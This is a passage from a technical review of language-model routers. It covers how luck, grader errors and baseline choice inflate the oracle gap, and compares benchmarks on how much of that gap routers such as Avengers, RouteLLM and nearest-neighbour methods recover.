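L is the number of models, G the number of runs per model, and σ the typical standard deviation of a single result. Quadrupling the runs per model halves the bias, while going from 2 models to 21 roughly doubles it.

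The derivation assumes normally distributed noise and models that are equally good on every question, so the formula predicts how the bias changes better than it predicts the bias's size. For the two identical models above, it gives 59 points, but the true figure is 25. In simulations with correlated models, Fowler and colleagues found that the bias shrank at different rates and followed a predictable curve only after around 50 runs.

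They had only ten runs per model, so they developed two corrections. One fits a curve to the oracle's score as the number of runs increases, then extends it to estimate the score with unlimited runs. The other is a statistical model in which each question has a difficulty and a topic, and each language model has an aptitude for each topic. It uses these to estimate each language model's probability of success on each question, and takes the highest for each question. They tested both on simulated data where they knew the right answer.

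The ten-run oracle overstated accuracy by 1.2% on average and by up to 8.7%. These percentages are relative to the oracle's score, so the overstatement is a larger share of the gap. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the correction lowered the oracle from 53.6% to 49.1%. The best single model scored 35.8%, so a quarter of the ten-run gap was luck.

Luck makes up much more of the measured oracle gap when each model is run only once. Fowler and colleagues also estimated the average score of a single-draw oracle, which runs each of the 21 models once and keeps any correct answer. The luck shares below are calculated from their figures.

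| Test | Best single model | Expected-performance oracle | Single-draw oracle | Luck share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 35.8% | 49.1% | 66.7% | 57% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 40.8% | 49.0% | 57.4% | 51% |
| LiveBench-IFEval (following instructions) | 80.0% | 87.4% | 92.7% | 42% |
| MedCalcBench (medical calculations) | 70.5% | 86.4% | 90.8% | 22% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 94.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 17% |
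| Average of all 16 tests | 82.4% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 31% |

Luck's median share of the measured oracle gap is around 15% over the 16 tests, and it is close to 5% on several programming tests. The two highest shares are on the tests where even the best model usually failed. With 21 models trying, occasional successes add up quickly. These shares rely on estimates from ten runs, so small differences between tests mean little.

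### Reruns at temperature zero

A model's results can change between runs even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. Lee ran fourteen models twice on the same 294 questions at temperature zero, with the same random seed. Of the 4,116 results, 221 (5.37%) changed, 115 from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right. We would expect about as many changes if 11% of the results were coin tosses and the rest were fixed.

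The changes were spread very unevenly across models and subjects. Gemini 3.7 Flash had none, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32. Coding questions accounted for 73 of the changes and mathematics for one.

The oracle gap was 31 questions in the first run and 25 in the second. When Lee counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times, the gap was 29, so most of it did not come from a single lucky run. This rule doesn't remove all luck, since a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly still gets it right both times in a quarter of cases. The rule also lowers the best single model's score, so the gap can grow or shrink.

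### Errors by automated graders

Grading errors can also look like complementarity. Suppose ten models all answer a question incorrectly, and the grader has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each answer. If its errors are independent, the oracle gets credit for 18% of such questions, because one mistaken acceptance is enough.

Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, scored four Gemma 4 models on two multiple-choice tests, using both the answer keys and a language-model judge, which was one of the four models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the judge understated the gain from using the largest model instead of the smallest, at 15.9 points compared with 28.9 by the answer key. On MedQA, a medical test, the judge overstated the gain, at 50.7 points compared with 40.4.

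The judge often gave low marks to responses that contained the correct letter but were terse or incomplete. A length limit had cut off 65% of the MMLU responses. On MedQA, the judge sometimes gave full marks to fluent medical explanations that ended in the wrong answer. Scoring against the answer keys also had a weakness, because Garg and Sagtani excluded responses from which they couldn't extract a letter. On MMLU, these made up as much as 12.4% of responses.

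These gains compare the smallest and largest models, so they aren't oracle gaps. But the judge's scores also imply an oracle gap of 21.2 points on MMLU, where at least one model solved 79.5% of the questions and the largest model solved 58.3%. According to the key, the largest model got only 17.9% of its readable answers wrong, which leaves less than 21.2 points for other models to add. On MedQA, the judge's scores imply a gap of 8.2 points, but under the key it could be as large as 16.7. Grading errors can therefore hide real complementarity as well as create false complementarity.

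Repeating runs doesn't correct for a judge that consistently favors one model's style. A router might even learn to exploit that preference, which would raise the fraction of the gap it recovers without improving its answers.

### Choosing the best model on the same questions

Luck also depends on which questions are used. If an evaluator picks the best single model from its results on a few hundred questions, that model probably got somewhat lucky with those questions. Shihab and colleagues prove that the measured oracle gap is then too small on average, or at best correct. Lucky runs bias the gap in the opposite direction.

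It doesn't make an ordinary confidence interval safe, however. Such an interval treats the winner as if the evaluator had chosen it in advance, and ignores the chance that another model is really the best. Shihab and colleagues construct a 95% interval that remains valid after the choice:

1. Calculate an interval for the oracle's accuracy, allowing a 2.5% chance of error.
2. Calculate an interval for every model's accuracy, dividing the other 2.5% equally among the models.
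3. For the lower limit of the gap, subtract the highest upper limit of any model from the oracle's lower limit.
4. For the upper limit of the gap, subtract the highest lower limit of any model from the oracle's upper limit.

The table shows the effect for eight small models on 200 to 300 questions per test, in percentage points.

| Test | Measured gap | Ordinary interval | Valid interval |
|---|---|---|---|
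| ARC-Challenge (science) | 9.7 | 6.6 to 13.6 | 1.6 to 18.1 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 28.0 | 23.0 to 33.4 | 16.2 to 39.3 |
| GSM8K | 20.0 | 14.7 to 26.2 | 4.1 to 35.6 |
| MMLU | 30.7 | 25.5 to 36.2 | 18.1 to 42.6 |

All four gaps remain above zero, but the valid intervals are more than twice as wide as the ordinary ones. In the earlier pilot, which had four models and 100 to 150 questions per test, two of the three gaps could no longer be distinguished from zero. The measured gap on GSM8K was 15 points, with an ordinary interval of 8 to 22 and a valid one of 0 to 39.4.

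The valid interval is deliberately cautious. An evaluator can often get a narrower one by choosing the baseline on half of the questions and measuring the gap on the other half. With this method, all three pilot gaps were above zero, and the interval for GSM8K was 5.8 to 26.7. The result applies to the chosen baseline, which may not be the truly best model.

Neither method removes the luck of individual runs. If models answer with some randomness, the interval describes the gap of a single-draw oracle. For the two identical models at the start, the interval would converge on 25 points as the number of questions grew, even though no router could gain anything.

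### When luck is a small part of the gap

The strongest evidence that luck is minor comes from *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested routers on a pool of nine models. To check whether single responses had inflated the oracle's accuracy, it sampled each model ten times per question and counted the model as correct if the majority of its answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the gap between the oracle and the best router remained.

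This check is good at removing rare successes. If each of the nine models has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, a single-draw oracle gets it right 87% of the time, but the chance that any model is right in at least six of ten samples is only about 6%. The check is much worse at removing luck when each model's chance is near 50%. At exactly 50%, the single-draw oracle is right 99.8% of the time and the chance that at least one model passes the check is still 98.6%, while a router would be right 50% of the time.

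Lu and colleagues' result therefore suggests that few of the oracle's successes were rare flukes, but luck's share of the gap could be well above 7%. Crediting each question with the best model's success rate instead of a majority label would give a better estimate from the same ten samples.

The formula for a single question explains much of the variation between studies. Luck is small when at least one model is reliable on most of the questions the pool can solve. In Chen's data, at least one model got all 30 responses right on 485 of the 500 GSM8K questions. Luck is also small for pools of deterministic solvers and for models with different specialties. It is large when many models each have a moderate or low chance of solving the same questions, as on hard programming tasks. In very strong pools, luck may amount to less than a percentage point but still make up a third of the gap.

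Luck alone can't explain why routers recover so little. In the data of Fowler and colleagues, luck made up an average of 31% of the oracle gap. If the same share applied to the experiment by Shihab and colleagues, the best trained router they tested would have recovered about 11% to 21% of the remaining gap, instead of 7.5% to 14.4% of the whole gap. The correction is probably smaller, because the models in that experiment used deterministic settings.

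## How much do language-model routers recover on unseen questions?

Three 2026 studies each compared many routers on the same models and questions, and the best router in each recovered between about 1% and 18% of the oracle gap. Simple routers did about as well as complicated ones, and some routers did worse than the best single model. One 2026 paper reports that routers using a language model's internal activations recovered up to about 46%. Routers have had more success at cutting costs, but a router can save a lot of money without recovering any of the gap.

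In all three studies, the unseen questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the results apply to familiar kinds of task. Shihab and colleagues advise retesting both the pool and the router when the kind of question changes.

### What routers compute

Most routers begin with an encoder, usually a small language model, that turns a query into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. Queries with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. The developer also needs a record of past queries and which models answered each one correctly. The main designs differ in how they use this record.

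A nearest-neighbour router looks up the past queries most similar to the new one. Suppose it has to choose between models A, B and C for the query "How many ways can six people sit around a circular table?" It compares the query's embedding with every stored embedding and finds the five closest:

| Past query | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seating guests in a row | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Arranging books on a shelf | 1 | 1 | 1 |
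| Choosing a committee | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Counting handshakes at a party | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Threading beads on a necklace | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The router sends the query to Model C because C has the highest average. This may be a mistake, because C got the necklace query wrong, and that is the only past query that also involves a circle. If C is generally bad at circular arrangements, its average over five loosely related queries obscures the weakness most relevant to this one.

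With five neighbours, one different result changes an average by 0.2. Using more neighbours makes the averages steadier but includes less similar queries. A router that used every past query as a neighbour would always choose the best single model. Lu and colleagues used 750 neighbours from about 300,000 past queries in their largest experiment.

A clustering router does most of this computation in advance. It groups past queries with similar embeddings and calculates each model's accuracy in each group. A new query then goes to the model with the highest accuracy in the nearest group. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran one such router, Avengers, with 64 groups. Avengers uses an existing encoder and needs no further neural-network training.

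Other routers learn a formula that predicts each model's chance of answering correctly. For the seating query, such a router might predict 0.65 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.75 for C, and would then choose C. Because it learns from all past queries, it can in principle pick up patterns that don't show in a few neighbouring queries. EmbedLLM also learns a compact numerical description of each model. GraphRouter represents tasks, queries and models as points in a network and predicts how well each model suits each query.

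Pairwise routers learn from comparisons between two models. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each model a score s for the query and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats C) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_C − s_A))

If C's score is 1 point higher than A's, C has a 73% chance of winning. The router chooses the model with the highest score. This design suits data in which people have said which of two answers they prefer, without marking either right or wrong. RouteLLM uses such preference data to choose between a strong model and a weak one. It calls the strong model when that model's estimated chance of winning is above a threshold.

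### Ten routing methods on shared model pools

Li and colleagues collected answers from 33 models on 21 datasets to test ten routing methods. One experiment used 20 small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 15 datasets. The other used 13 large models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 10 harder datasets. In each experiment, the developers' own routers were trained on 70% of the questions and tested on the other 30%, and the results were averaged over five random splits.

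The table shows the results for the small models. The recovered fractions are calculated from the published averages.

| Method | Average accuracy | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.79% | −0.81 |
| RouterDC | 61.33% | −0.28 |
| Best single model (Qwen3-8B) | 68.01% | 0 |
| GraphRouter | 70.29% | 0.10 |
| EmbedLLM | 71.24% | 0.14 |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.88% | 0.16 |
| Avengers | 71.94% | 0.17 |
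| Best model for each dataset | 73.10% | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 91.64% | 1 |

Avengers gained 3.93 points over Qwen3-8B out of a possible 23.63. MODEL-SAT came within 0.06 points of Avengers, but it trains about 14 billion parameters, more than any of the models it chooses between has. RouterDC trains about 7 billion parameters and did considerably worse than always using Qwen3-8B.

The second-to-last row shows what a user could score by sending each question to the model that did best on its dataset. No router matched that score. Against this stronger baseline, Avengers has a recovered fraction of −0.06. A user who runs only one kind of task and already knows the best model for it might therefore gain nothing from a router like this.

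Part of the 23.63-point gap is probably luck. Each model answered each question once, at a low but nonzero temperature, so the oracle's score can include lucky answers. When the choice is among a few labels, 20 models that guess differently will often include one that guesses right. On EmoryNLP, a test of recognizing emotions in dialogue, the best model scored 39.6%, Avengers 37.8% and the oracle 76.5%. In the data of Fowler and colleagues, luck made up 31% of the gap on average. If it made up the same share of the whole gap here, Avengers would have recovered 24% of the rest.

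The results for the large models were similar. GPT-5 was the best single model at 65.96%, and the oracle scored 85.66%. Avengers-Pro, a version of Avengers with an adjustable preference for cheaper models, reached 68.58% at its most accurate setting, a recovered fraction of 0.13. This is a gain of 2.62 percentage points over GPT-5, which Li and colleagues describe as up to 4% because they measure it relative to GPT-5's score.

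Most of this gain came from SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems. GPT-5 solved only 16.7% of them in this experiment, while Avengers-Pro solved 35.2% by sending the questions to other models. The router also beat GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests. It did slightly worse than GPT-5 on the other seven datasets. Leaving out SWE-Bench would reduce the recovered fraction from 0.13 to 0.05.

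### A commercial router

Li and colleagues also tested the automatic router of OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many providers' models. It averaged 49.67%, which they report as 24.7% below GPT-5. But GPT-5's average covers ten datasets and OpenRouter's covers nine, because OpenRouter had no score on τ²-Bench, a test of using software tools. On the nine shared datasets, GPT-5 averaged 65.56%, so OpenRouter was 15.9 points behind, or 24.2% in relative terms.

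OpenRouter chose from its own list of models, which users couldn't change. The list included GPT-5, and the router did much worse than it would have by always calling that model. Its recovered fraction is therefore negative, but calculating it exactly would require knowing how the other models on the list would have done on these questions. The result applies to the service as it was around December 2025. OpenRouter may have designed the router to balance accuracy against price or speed, but on the nine shared datasets the router cost only 23% less than GPT-5.

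RouterArena, a 2025 platform for comparing routers, has a similar limitation. According to Li and colleagues, it has 8,400 questions from 23 datasets and scores each routing system together with the models it uses. These scores are useful for choosing between complete services. But RouterArena doesn't publish each model's result on each question, so readers can't tell from its data whether a service did well because of its router or its models.

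### Twenty-one routers on five benchmarks

Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 18 published routing methods and three standard baselines with up to six encoders each. For each combination, they tried a range of designs and settings and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. The table gives average accuracy over the encoders.

| Benchmark | Models in pool | Best router | Nearest neighbour | Range of top five (points) | Best router's distance below oracle (points) |
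|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.39% | 80.39% | 0.04 | 11.30 |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.38% | 68.36% | 0.07 | 14.27 |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.51% | 67.16% | 0.52 | 30.46 |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.12% | 82.08% | 0.23 | 12.69 |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.85% | 86.78% | 0.21 | 11.05 |

EmbedLLM here refers to a benchmark, not the router of the same name. When results are not averaged over encoders, the best combination of router and encoder on each benchmark scored about 10.7 to 29.7 points below the oracle.

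The top five methods differed little, averaging from 76.79% to 77.01% over the five benchmarks. They included a trained router (Zooter), nearest neighbour, a rating system based on pairwise comparisons (Elo) and a clustering router (Avengers-Pro). Nearest neighbour came second, 0.06 points behind Zooter. The choice of encoder also made little difference to most of the leading methods.

Being close together doesn't show that these routers are any better than the best single model, and Lu and colleagues don't list that model's score for each benchmark. They do state that the oracle's lead over it ranged from 11.4 to 37.2 points. Their detailed results allow an estimate for three of the benchmarks:

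- On RouterBench, two different routers scored exactly 80.27% with several encoders, as they would if they had sent every query to the same model. That score is 11.4 points below the oracle, which matches the smallest lead. If it belongs to the best single model, the best router gained 0.12 points and recovered about 1% of the gap.
- On Nine-by-30k, the same two routers repeatedly scored 67.34%. If that is the best single model's score, the best router recovered about 7%.
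- The largest lead, 37.2 points, can only belong to EmbedLLM, since the scores on the other benchmarks are too high for it. The best router there was 30.46 points below the oracle, so it recovered about 18%.

The 1% on RouterBench helps explain why so many methods tied there. Fifteen of the 21 were within 0.12 points of 80.27%, so they did about as well as a single model. The 18% on EmbedLLM is also less impressive than it looks. With 112 models in the pool, an excellent selector would have far more to gain, and a single-draw oracle has many more chances of a lucky answer.

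Scaling up training improved the routers only slightly. Lu and colleagues increased the training data on Nine-by-30k from about 23,000 queries to about 302,000, used an encoder three times as large and trained the encoder together with the router. These changes together raised the average accuracy of eight routers from 68.14% to 69.38%. More data alone added 0.47 points, and the larger encoder alone added 0.13.

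Lu and colleagues describe the average improvement as closing 8.5% of the oracle gap, and the largest as closing 14.6%. These figures measure progress towards the oracle from each router's earlier score, whereas the recovered fraction measures it from the best single model's score. Using the estimate of 67.34% for the best single model, the average router's recovered fraction rose from about 5% to 13%, a large relative improvement that took 13 times as much data.

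### Small models and small samples

Shihab and colleagues tested routers on the same eight small models and four tests they used to measure the oracle gap. For the main comparison, they split the questions into five parts and predicted the results in each part with routers trained on the other four. The strongest router was a fine-tuned encoder that made a separate prediction for each model.

| Test | Best single model | Best router | Oracle | Extra correct answers | Recovered |
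|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 87.3% | 88.7% | 97.0% | 4 of 300 | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag | 65.7% | 68.3% | 93.7% | 8 of 300 | 9.3% |
| GSM8K | 66.0% | 67.5% | 86.0% | 3 of 200 | 7.5% |
| MMLU | 60.7% | 63.0% | 91.3% | 7 of 300 | 7.6% |

The router answered 22 more of the 1,100 questions correctly than the baseline, which used the best single model on each test. That baseline was harder to beat than the one Li and colleagues used.

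With so few extra answers, the gain could be due to chance. Shihab and colleagues calculated intervals for the gain of the best of eleven policies: three routers, including the strongest, and eight policies that each always use one model. Like their intervals for the oracle gap, these are deliberately conservative and account for picking the winner from the test results. They run from 0 to 12.2 points on ARC-Challenge, 0 to 18.8 on HellaSwag, 0 to 20.9 on GSM8K and 0 to 17.5 on MMLU.

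So the data are consistent with no gain, but also with gains much larger than those measured. The lower limit on the gain can't be negative, because always using the best model is one of the eleven policies. A similar calculation gives stronger evidence that a gap remains between the best policy and the oracle. The lower limit on that gap was 17.5 points of accuracy on MMLU, but only 1.1 points on ARC-Challenge.

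Nearest neighbour, one of the best methods in the study by Lu and colleagues, gained an average of only 0.1 points here, probably because it had less training data. These routers had a few hundred questions per test to learn from, while Lu and colleagues had at least 18,000 per benchmark. With so few past questions, even the closest one may have little in common with the new question.

### Two more favourable results

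NVIDIA's *LLM Router: Rethinking Routing with Prefill Activations* (March 2026) reports closing about 46% of the gap at best. Prefill is the stage at which a language model processes a prompt, before it writes anything. Activations from this stage are still a pre-answer signal, but they result from much more processing than an ordinary embedding. They might, for example, reflect how difficult a question is for the model as well as its subject.

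The 46% recovered using activations is a best result, so it isn't directly comparable with an average over 10 or 15 datasets. Recovery varies a lot between tests, and in the study by Lu and colleagues it ranged from about 1% to 18%. But 46% is about two and a half times the top of that range, which makes activations the most promising of the signals considered here. Other work with internal signals has been less successful. Lu and colleagues cite earlier probes of model internals that left large gaps to the oracle.

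Switchcraft is a router for tool calls, in which a language model asks another program to do something, such as search a database. Switchcraft reports accuracy close to the oracle's at 84% lower cost. This could be useful because systems that act on a user's behalf make many such calls, many of which may be easy enough for a cheap model.

However, a router can come close to the oracle's accuracy and still have a low recovered fraction. If the best single model scored 94% and the oracle 96%, a router that scored 94% would be only 2 points below the oracle but would have recovered none of its advantage. It could still be worth using if it cost much less than the best single model.

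### Recovering accuracy and saving money

Many routers let the user choose how much accuracy to give up for a lower price. Lu and colleagues used this score, with costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − λ) × predicted chance of success − λ × cost

When λ is 0, the score depends only on accuracy. In the seating example, suppose model C costs 0.5 and model A costs 0.1. With λ at 0.4, C scores 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.28, and A scores 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.32. The router now chooses A, even though it still predicts that C is more likely to be right.

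Li and colleagues' large-model experiment shows that accuracy and savings can differ considerably. The costs and recovered fractions below are calculated from their published totals.

| System | Accuracy | Cost compared with GPT-5 | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 65.96% | 100% | 0 |
| Avengers-Pro, most accurate setting | 68.58% | 98% | 0.13 |
| Avengers-Pro, cheaper setting | 66.21% | 70% | 0.01 |
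| GraphRouter, accuracy first | 67.79% | 120% | 0.09 |
| RouteLLM | 67.67% | 89% | 0.09 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.71% | 47% | −0.32 |
| HybridLLM | 57.56% | 15% | −0.43 |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 55.74% | 6% | −0.52 |
| Oracle | 85.66% | 18% | 1 |

Avengers-Pro could beat GPT-5's accuracy by 2.62 points at almost the same cost, or match it at up to 31.7% lower cost, but not both at once. The 31.7% is slightly optimistic because Li and colleagues chose the cheapest suitable setting after seeing the results of 101 settings. A developer who guessed a setting slightly too low could have saved 38% but ended up 0.7 points below GPT-5.

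HybridLLM cut costs by 85%, about as much as Switchcraft reports, but lost 8.4 points of accuracy. Savings alone are therefore a poor measure of how well a router chooses. A fairer test of a two-model system is to compare it with a random mixture of the same two models. FrugalGPT, a cascade that tries Qwen3-235B first and sometimes calls GPT-5, fails this test. Sending a random 44% of questions to GPT-5 and the rest to Qwen3-235B would have cost the same and scored about 60.2%, half a point more than FrugalGPT. RouteLLM, which used the same two models, passes easily, since no mixture of them can beat GPT-5's average.

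A router's reported saving also depends on which model it is compared with. At one setting, Avengers-Pro scored 60.38%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 60.80%, for 6% of the cost. That is a 94% saving, but GPT-5 was also cheaper than Gemini 2.5 Pro in this experiment, and more accurate. A saving is most informative when it is measured against the best single model at equal accuracy.

The other two studies also found savings. In the experiment by Shihab and colleagues, cost-aware routers improved accuracy slightly at 62% to 78% of the reference cost. Lu and colleagues found that the methods still nearly tied when cost was counted. With λ at 0.5, the top five methods on Nine-by-30k were within about 0.2 points of each other, and nearest neighbour or simple clustering came first on each of the other four benchmarks.

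In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the oracle cost 82% less than GPT-5 because it always picked the cheapest model that got the question right. Cheap models can clearly answer many of the questions. A router can save money by recognizing questions that several models can answer, even if it can't identify the one model that succeeds on a hard question.

### The three comparisons on one scale

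The table gives the best router's recovered fraction in each experiment. The choice of baseline changes even the sign of the results from Li and colleagues, so comparing their fractions with those of Shihab and colleagues requires accounting for the baseline.

| Study | Pool | Baseline | Test questions | Oracle gap (points) | Best router's gain (points) | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
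| Li and colleagues, small models | 20 models, 7–9 billion parameters | One model for all 15 datasets | 30% of 11,480, five splits | 23.6 | 3.9 | 0.17 |
| Same experiment | Same | Best model on each dataset, chosen from the test results | Same | 18.5 | −1.2 | −0.06 |
| Li and colleagues, large models | 13 models, including GPT-5 | One model for all 10 datasets | 30% of 12,446, five splits | 19.7 | 2.6 | 0.13 |
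| Same experiment | Same | Best model on each dataset, chosen from the test results | Same | 16.5 | −0.6 | −0.04 |
| Lu and colleagues, RouterBench | 11 models | One model, score inferred | Public test set | 11.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Lu and colleagues, Nine-by-30k | 9 models | One model, score inferred | 5,000 | 15.3 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Lu and colleagues, EmbedLLM | 112 models | One model, score inferred | Public test set | 37.2 | 6.7 | 0.18 |
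| Shihab and colleagues | 8 models, 0.5–7 billion parameters | Best model on each of four tests | 200–300 per test | 9.7–30.7 | 1.4–2.6 | 0.08–0.14 |

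## Why do routers stop so far short of the oracle?

Current routers are fairly good at matching broad kinds of question to models, but poor at predicting which model will succeed on a particular hard question. This may be because the query doesn't contain the information routers need, because they haven't learned to extract it, or because there are only broad patterns to learn. The evidence suggests that queries contain more usable information than routers extract, but it doesn't show how much more.

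### What a failed router can't prove

In a hypothetical odd-even pool of two models, model A solves every question whose last number is odd, and model B solves the rest. In a hypothetical coin-toss pool, also of two models, a coin tossed after each question arrives decides which model will succeed. In both pools, each model averages 50% and the oracle scores 100%. A router that groups questions by topic would score about 50% in both and recover none of the oracle's advantage.

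Routers failed in both pools, though a one-line rule about the last number would match the oracle in the odd-even pool. No rule based on the query could beat 50% in the coin-toss pool.

A signal gives no gain exactly when no model beats the best single model at any value of that signal. This is true of the topic in both the odd-even and coin-toss pools, but of the full text only in the coin-toss pool. A failed router shows only what one kind of router learned from one set of data.

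Shihab and colleagues give three reasons why a router might fail even though the signal is useful. The router may be unable to represent the best rule, training may not find that rule, or the training labels may be poor. For example, the labels may name only one model as the right choice when several answered the question correctly. The router then learns to treat choosing any of the others as a mistake.

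Showing that a signal is nearly useless requires an upper limit on what the best possible rule could gain. For a short list of categories, Shihab and colleagues derive one as follows:

1. For each category and model, calculate a confidence interval for the share of all questions that fall in that category and that the model answers correctly.
2. In each category, take the highest upper limit of any model, and add these up.
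3. Subtract the highest lower limit on any single model's overall accuracy.

If the result is small, no rule based on those categories can gain much. A rule based on the full text still might.

If a model always gives the same response to the same query and the test has a fixed answer key, the full text of the query determines whether the model succeeds. The models in the experiment by Shihab and colleagues ran with deterministic settings, so in principle the text determined the oracle's choice on every question. For models that answer with some randomness, the text determines each model's probability of success, and the best possible router would match the expected-performance oracle. Such a router would miss only the random variation between runs, which made up an average of 31% of the gap in the data of Fowler and colleagues.

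The rest of the oracle's advantage may still be unrecoverable in practice. To be sure which model will succeed, a router might have to simulate every model and work out the correct answer itself, which would make the models unnecessary. How much a router can recover in practice therefore depends on how well it can predict success with far less computation.

### Routers mostly choose models that are strong overall

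Lu and colleagues conclude that routers learn which models are good on average but not which will succeed on an individual query. They call this a correctness-prediction bottleneck. To test it, they separated out hard queries, which they defined as those that one to three models answered correctly, or one to 33 in the pool of 112 models. The table shows averages over 12 routers.

| Benchmark | Hard queries, share of all | Wrong choices on hard queries | Wrong choices on easier queries | Hard queries' share of the distance to the oracle |
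|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT/SPROUT | 8.5% | 65.5% | 5.4% | 53.3% |
| RouterBench | 13.2% | 51.5% | 4.6% | 64.1% |
| Nine-by-30k | 14.0% | 66.4% | 7.3% | 64.8% |
| R2-Bench | 16.0% | 52.3% | 4.9% | 68.0% |
| EmbedLLM | 43.2% | 57.0% | 10.8% | 80.7% |

Some of this concentration follows from the definition of a hard query. With nine models, a random choice fails on eight ninths of the questions that only one model can answer, but on only one ninth of those that eight can answer. Any imperfect selector will therefore make more of its mistakes on hard queries.

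Comparing routers with a random choice on the hard queries alone is more informative. In Nine-by-30k, at most three of the nine models answered each hard query correctly, so a random choice would succeed at most 33% of the time. The nearest-neighbour router succeeded on 34%. On RouterBench, it succeeded on 48% of the hard queries, compared with at most 27% for a random choice. Always calling the strongest model might do about as well, so even this advantage may not reflect anything specific to the query.

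The routers' choices suggest the same thing. The routers picked the model with the best overall record far more often than any other, and about as often on hard queries as on all queries. The correct answers to hard queries were spread much more evenly across the pool than the routers' picks were.

But favouring the strongest model isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose that on one kind of hard question, model A succeeds 50% of the time and models B and C 30% each. If the router can't tell these questions apart, its best policy is to call A every time, even though A gives only 45% of the three models' correct answers. The pattern that Lu and colleagues found shows that routers lack good predictions for individual hard queries, but it doesn't show whether they failed to learn something or had nothing more to learn.

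Lu and colleagues also measured how often a router scored a model that succeeded above one that failed on the same query. Random scores would do this half the time. A nearest-neighbour router, which simply looks up similar queries, did it 66.5% of the time on Nine-by-30k and 88.7% on R2-Bench. None of the 11 other routers beat it by more than 0.6 points on any benchmark, so the more elaborate routers learned little that the lookup had missed. The figures don't show how much the routers learned from the queries, because ranking the models by their average accuracy would also do better than chance.

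Some pairs of routers chose different models on as many as 70% of queries, yet the median difference in accuracy between two routers was only 0.3 to 0.6 points, depending on the benchmark. When two routers disagreed, the models they chose were usually both right or both wrong. Exactly one model was right in typically 10% to 23% of disagreements, and in those cases each router had chosen the correct model about half the time. We would expect this if many of the routers' choices were close to arbitrary.

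### Rare successes that routers miss

Li and colleagues found the same weakness in their pool of 20 small models. On 410 of the test questions (11.9%), at most three models gave the correct answer. The Avengers router got 24.6% of these questions right and EmbedLLM got 23.2%. Choosing a model at random would have got at most 15% right, so both routers beat chance but missed about three quarters of the questions.

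Li and colleagues describe such misses as the main reason for the remaining gap to the oracle, but their published results suggest a slightly smaller role. Avengers' failures on these 410 questions make up about 9% of the test set. With datasets weighted by size, Avengers scored about 19.6 points below the oracle, so these failures account for a little under half of the gap. The rest comes from questions that four or more models answered correctly.

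Each model answered only once, so some of the correct answers that routers missed were probably lucky guesses, which a router can't learn to predict. If 20 models guessed at random on a question with four options, five would be right on average. When only one or two are right, it is therefore often because most of the pool made the same mistake, and the exceptions may or may not have understood the question.

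### More data and better encoders

Better training should help if routers have not learned enough, but it closed only a small part of the gap to the oracle in the data-scaling experiment by Lu and colleagues. They used 13 times as much data and a larger encoder, and fine-tuned the encoder for routing. Together, these changes raised the accuracy of eight routers by an average of 1.24 points, with gains ranging from 0.31 to 2.13 points. The routers were still an average of 13.27 points below the oracle.

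| Change | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Larger encoder only | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.42 |
| More data only | 0.47 |
| More data and fine-tuning | 1.19 |
| All three | 1.24 |

More data and fine-tuning together gained more than the sum of their separate effects (0.89 points). This suggests that the queries contained information that the original encoders left out and that routers could not learn from the smaller dataset. But the difference is only about 15 of the 5,000 test questions, and nearest neighbour, with the same extra data and larger encoder but no fine-tuning, matched the eight fine-tuned routers' average of 69.38%.

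More of the same data seems unlikely to close the 13-point gap to the oracle. The larger dataset, about 302,000 queries, raised the accuracy of fine-tuned routers with the smaller encoder by 0.77 points. If accuracy kept rising by the same amount each time the data grew by the same factor, one more point would take between eight and nine million queries, each answered by all nine models. This is a rough estimate because it relies on only two dataset sizes.

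The choice of encoder also made little difference relative to the 23.6-point oracle gap in the experiment by Li and colleagues. When they swapped an encoder with about 7 billion parameters for one with 22.7 million, Avengers fell from 71.94% to 71.03% and EmbedLLM from 71.24% to 70.95%. GraphRouter fell further, from 70.29% to 68.05%, which erased almost all of its advantage over the best single model (68.01%).

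The text may contain more useful information than these results suggest. Developers typically train encoders to place texts with similar meanings close together, but two questions can be similar in meaning and still differ in the one detail that makes a model fail. A larger encoder trained the same way may miss the same details. The NVIDIA router that recovered up to 46% of the gap used a language model's activations instead. If that result holds on other pools, it will be good evidence that the usual embeddings discard useful information.

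### How much can task types explain?

A much simpler possibility is that most of the useful information is in the task type. Lee tested this with the 14 models and 294 questions from the rerun experiment (98 questions, each in Korean, English and Hindi). The questions covered seven task types, including multiple-choice knowledge, school arithmetic, tool calls and competitive programming. The scores below count only answers that were right in both runs.

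Lee then gave each group of questions the model that had done best on it. The recovered fractions below are calculated from the results.

| Rule | Correct answers | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all questions | 245 | 0 |
| One model per language | 248 | 0.10 |
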